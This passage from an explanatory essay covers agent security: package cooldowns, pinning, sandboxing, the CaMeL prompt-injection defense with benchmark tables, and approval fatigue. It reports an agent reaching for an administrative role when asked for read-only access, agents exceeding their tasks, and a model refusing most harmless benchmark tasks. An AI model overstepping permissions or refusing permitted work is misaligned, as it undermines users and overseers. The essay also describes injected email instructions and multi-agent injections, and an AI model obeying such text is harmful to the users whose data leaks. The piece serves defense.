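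Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules for action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the difference has, if anything, grown. But the companies take similar approaches to third-party text. Anthropic usually prefers judgment, but here it has adopted something close to a rule by telling its models not to treat such text as commands. OpenAI tells its models to use "context, common sense, and careful judgment" with instructions from tools, despite its usual preference for rules, and accepts that explicit rules won't capture everything that matters as systems become more autonomous.

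This combination seems right, but a model may not have the facts it needs to make the required judgment. It can't tell from a skill's text how many other skills in the same registry are malicious, and what it learned in training may be months out of date. OpenAI recommends that developers describe each tool well enough for the model to assess its trustworthiness and possible side effects, for example whether a command line runs on the user's own computer or in a disposable test environment. A developer could add a measured rate to that description, such as "About one in 300 skills in this registry was malicious in May," which would be more informative than a general warning to be careful.

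## Which checks let an agent trust more safely?

Waiting a week before installing a new version of a package would have avoided eight of ten supply chain attacks in one review, and the delay does little harm if security fixes are exempt. Running a program where it can't reach anything valuable helps even when nobody has noticed that the program is hostile. Asking the user helps much less than people tend to assume. The 1,053 people in one test stopped a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

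These checks change different parts of the break-even calculation. Checks on the item lower the probability that the agent uses a hostile one, while sandboxes and narrow permissions reduce the loss if it does. A confirmation step gives a person a chance to correct the agent's mistake before it causes harm.

### Waiting before installing a new version

In September 2025, an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up a password and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together, these packages are downloaded more than two billion times a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that the malicious versions were available for roughly two hours. An agent that ignored versions less than three days old would not have installed any of them.

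Even registries that respond quickly need time to block a malicious package. In the LiteLLM takeover, the first report reached PyPI after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to quarantine the package. The same campaign hit the telnyx package, which was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* calculates that waiting even 12 hours before installing a new release would have blocked the Axios attack and the earlier s1ngularity attack, though the usual advice is to wait a week.

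In William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, cited in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight had a window of less than a week. A three-day wait would have outlasted all 12 takeovers that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the longest of which lasted two and a half days. By the 3/n rule, however, that result is consistent with a wait that misses up to a quarter of attacks. About 80% is therefore a reasonable estimate for takeovers of popular packages. If waiting removes 80% of hostile versions, an agent can accept about five times the possible loss for the same gain.

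The estimate is probably too high for malicious packages in general, because known attacks are disproportionately those found quickly. The key-stealing package described in *CHASE* stayed on PyPI for more than three and a half years, so no practical wait would have helped. Attackers can also publish code that stays inactive until the usual waiting period is over.

The main drawback of waiting is that users get security fixes later. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026, but it proposes known security fixes immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The exemption can't cover a fix released before anyone has disclosed the flaw, because the fix looks like an ordinary update. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026),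 which examined the Java registry Maven, found that most projects miss the chance to adopt such fixes early anyway, because they update on their own routine schedule. The three-day wait therefore matters mainly to the few projects that would have updated at once.

An agent should check a published advisory, not the release notes, to confirm that a release is a security fix, because an attacker who has taken over a package can also write its release notes.

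*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait depend on others to discover attacks. This is partly true. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, and there would be fewer such reports if everyone waited. But PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically after reports from trusted security researchers, who look for malware whether or not they want to use the package. Universal waiting would probably slow detection, but it wouldn't stop it.

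Few projects had chosen a waiting period before it became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted one by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common choice. Dependabot's waiting period doesn't protect an agent that runs an install command itself. To protect that agent, the operator has to set a minimum package age in the installer, which PyPI recommends doing once for the whole machine.

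### Pinned versions, popularity and provenance

Pinning means telling an installer to use one exact version of a package. A lock file pins all of a project's packages and records each one's checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents. If someone changes a package, its checksum no longer matches and the installer rejects the package.

Pinning a package to an exact version takes almost no effort and would prevent an attack described in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). In January 2026, researchers at the company SafeDep showed that a skill's author could publish a harmless script that requires another package without specifying its version. The author could later publish a malicious version of that package, which the script would install the next time it ran. A reviewer can't detect this beforehand because the malicious code doesn't exist yet.

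A pinned version keeps its security flaws as well as its good behavior, so somebody still has to update it. Waiting and pinning therefore work best together, with the agent using the pinned version until a newer one is old enough.

The age of a package and the age of a version are separate pieces of evidence. An old, popular package is unlikely to be a typosquat, but its newest version could still come from a takeover.

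A publisher's name is weak evidence because it can be easy to fake. In the TanStack attack, the malicious change carried the name "claude", which made it look like the work of Anthropic's coding agent. A verified account is better evidence, but an attacker who steals the account gets its reputation too.

Provenance records have a similar limit. TanStack's malicious versions had valid records, as did at least 32 packages that an attacker published in June 2026 through a Red Hat employee's stolen GitHub account, according to Unit 42. A missing record can be more informative. If every earlier release has a record and the newest one doesn't, someone may have published it with a stolen key. File size was another clue in the Red Hat attack. In the sample that Unit 42 analyzed, the main file had grown from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes.

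### Limiting what an attack can cost

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files a program can read and which outside addresses it can contact. The earlier setup command saves the user $10 if it is harmless and costs $10,000 if it steals the user's keys. In a sandbox that contains no keys, the worst result might be $100 of lost work, which would raise the break-even probability from 0.1% to 9%. At ClawHub's rate of one in 327, running the command would gain the user almost $10 on average instead of losing $21.

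Unlike a scanner, a sandbox doesn't depend on anybody recognizing the attack, so it also protects against the hostile items missing from every count in the earlier sections.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. An agent that publishes code, for example, needs a network connection and a publishing key, and each exception to the sandbox gives a hostile program more to exploit. Temporary keys reduce the risk but don't remove it. A thief has to use them almost immediately, which the TanStack attackers did.

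Narrow permissions limit the loss when an agent follows a hostile instruction. An agent that only needs to read invoices shouldn't be able to make payments. Agents don't always choose the narrowest permission. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the action.

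Even well-chosen permissions don't keep an agent to its task. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more there than anyone had asked.

### How CaMeL handles an email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents outside text from determining the agent's actions. It builds on Simon Willison's idea of splitting an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text.

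Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to send the accountant the total from Harbor Supplies' latest invoice, and the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to forward the shop's customer list to an outside address.

1. The planning model reads only the owner's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the latest email from Harbor Supplies, extracts the total, looks up the accountant's address in the owner's contacts and sends the total there.
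2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the planning model can't see it.
3. The interpreter labels the email with its source and with the people who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls these labels capabilities.
4. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the email and returns the total. It has no tools, so the hidden line can't make it forward anything.
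5. The interpreter gives the total the same labels as the email it came from.
6. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policy. If the policy allows the accountant to see invoices, the message goes out.

The hidden line can still make the quarantined model return the wrong total. The labels record where a number came from, but not whether it is correct.

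The labels are necessary because dividing the agent in two isn't enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model reads an email and drafts a reply. An injection in the email makes the model copy private notes into the draft, which the agent then sends as planned. The notes leak even though the injection added no action to the plan. When the researchers added labels and a check before sending, the message did not go out.

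### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable number of tasks. Later tests confirm that CaMeL is secure but often show it completing fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The SecureClaw design, which is newer and lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59 but did not stop every attack.

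In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models. They divided each AgentDojo task among several agents, one of which coordinated the rest. The table shows results for four of their five models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
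|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

Fable 5 refused to do 52 harmless tasks out of 97, and its completion figures exclude them. The researchers suspect that it recognized the benchmark as a security test.

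The few attacks that got past CaMeL all worked the same way. In one, the coordinating agent copied text from a website into its instructions for the messaging agent. That agent treated the instructions as coming from its user and sent a malicious link to a third person. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' own version, passes outside text between agents separately from the instructions. No attack succeeded against it.

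Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model has to commit to a program before it sees any data. CaMeL completed none of the *AgentDyn* tasks for the same reason.

Stronger models write better programs, so their task completion falls less. They also have less to gain on this benchmark because they already resist nearly all of its attacks. With GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by about 21 percentage points and prevented no attacks. The reason to use it with such a model is to protect against attacks that are not in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a determined attacker who adapts to GPT-5.5 could probably achieve a success rate above zero, whereas CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is.

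That protection still requires correct software and a suitable policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some ways in which untrusted data affects a value, leaving the value labeled as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies on where data may go, so their results cover only attacks that change the agent's actions.

A design like CaMeL therefore makes most sense for predictable tasks where the possible loss is large, such as sending payments or handling customer records. For open-ended research by an agent with no access to anything valuable, its drawbacks would far outweigh the protection it adds.

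### Why people approve dangerous requests

Many agents ask the user for approval before doing anything risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

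The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But smaller studies suggest the same thing. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the requests.

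*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script contains.

The rarity of dangerous requests probably makes the problem worse. In visual search experiments, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Most users have likewise seen hundreds of harmless requests before the first dangerous one. Anthropic didn't vary how often dangerous commands appeared, so its experiment doesn't test this directly.

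### Asking less often

Each unnecessary request takes up the user's time and may make the next important one easier to miss. Suppose one action in 10,000 is hostile and would cost $10,000, and reading a request takes ten cents' worth of the user's time. If the user catches 17% of hostile actions, each request prevents an average loss of 17 cents and is worth making, but at a catch rate of 5% it prevents only 5 cents and isn't. If a hostile action could cost at most $100, the request isn't worth making even at a catch rate of 17%.

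Agents should therefore save confirmations for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as paying an invoice, deleting a database or publishing a package. A confirmation request should show the consequence as well as the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests telling users whether they could recover from an action and giving stronger warnings when they couldn't.

Asking users to approve a whole plan may also work better than asking them to approve each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably concern quality rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans.

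Labels like CaMeL's can reduce the number of requests further, because the agent needs to ask only when an action would break the policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent built on Microsoft's FIDES system. Using OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking, compared with 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

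Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a text once instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. But an attacker may have added one of those jobs, and a single careless click would approve it along with the rest. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so Kolluri and colleagues seem much too optimistic when they assume that the user would notice and stop any harmful action.

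### Testing an agent's probabilities

An agent's trust is calibrated if the probabilities it states match what happens. Of all the packages to which it gives a 1% chance of being malicious, about 1% should turn out to be malicious. To test this, an operator can record the agent's estimates, group the items by estimate, and later count the hostile ones in each group. The figures in this example are invented:

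| Agent's estimate | Items | Hostile items expected | Hostile items found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 | 11 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 34 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| All items | 102,100 | 50 | 50 |

The totals match exactly, but the agent is poorly calibrated. It is too trusting of items in the 1% group, where the real rate is 1.7%, and far too suspicious of items in the 20% group, where the real rate is 5%.

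The first group looks fine, but 100,000 items are weaker evidence than they seem, because precision depends on the number of hostile items in the sample. Eleven hostile items are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about half to twice the agent's estimate. Measuring a rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 hostile items. Finding that many takes a million items at a rate of one in 10,000, and more than 12 million pages at the web's rate of eight injected pages per million. The operator needs even more if the hostile items come in bursts, as they do in package takeovers.

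Simple accuracy is no substitute. If one item in 10,000 is hostile, an agent that calls everything harmless is right 99.99% of the time.

Nobody can inspect a million packages by hand to find out which were hostile. An operator can instead check every package the agent considered risky and a random sample of the rest, then scale up the results from the sample. A small sample can still miss the rare hostile packages among those the agent trusted.

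Another option is to test the agent on a collection in which half the items are hostile. This shows how well the agent separates hostile items from harmless ones, but its probabilities need correcting before use in settings where the share of hostile items differs. If the agent correctly gives an item in that collection a 99% chance of being hostile, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 99. Where only one item in 10,000 is hostile, the same evidence gives a probability of about 1%.

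The operator should also compare the agent's estimates with its actions. An agent might correctly estimate a 1% chance that a setup command is hostile, then run it outside a sandbox even though the break-even probability is 0.1%. That decision would lose the user about $90 on average, and a calibration test would miss it because the estimate was correct.
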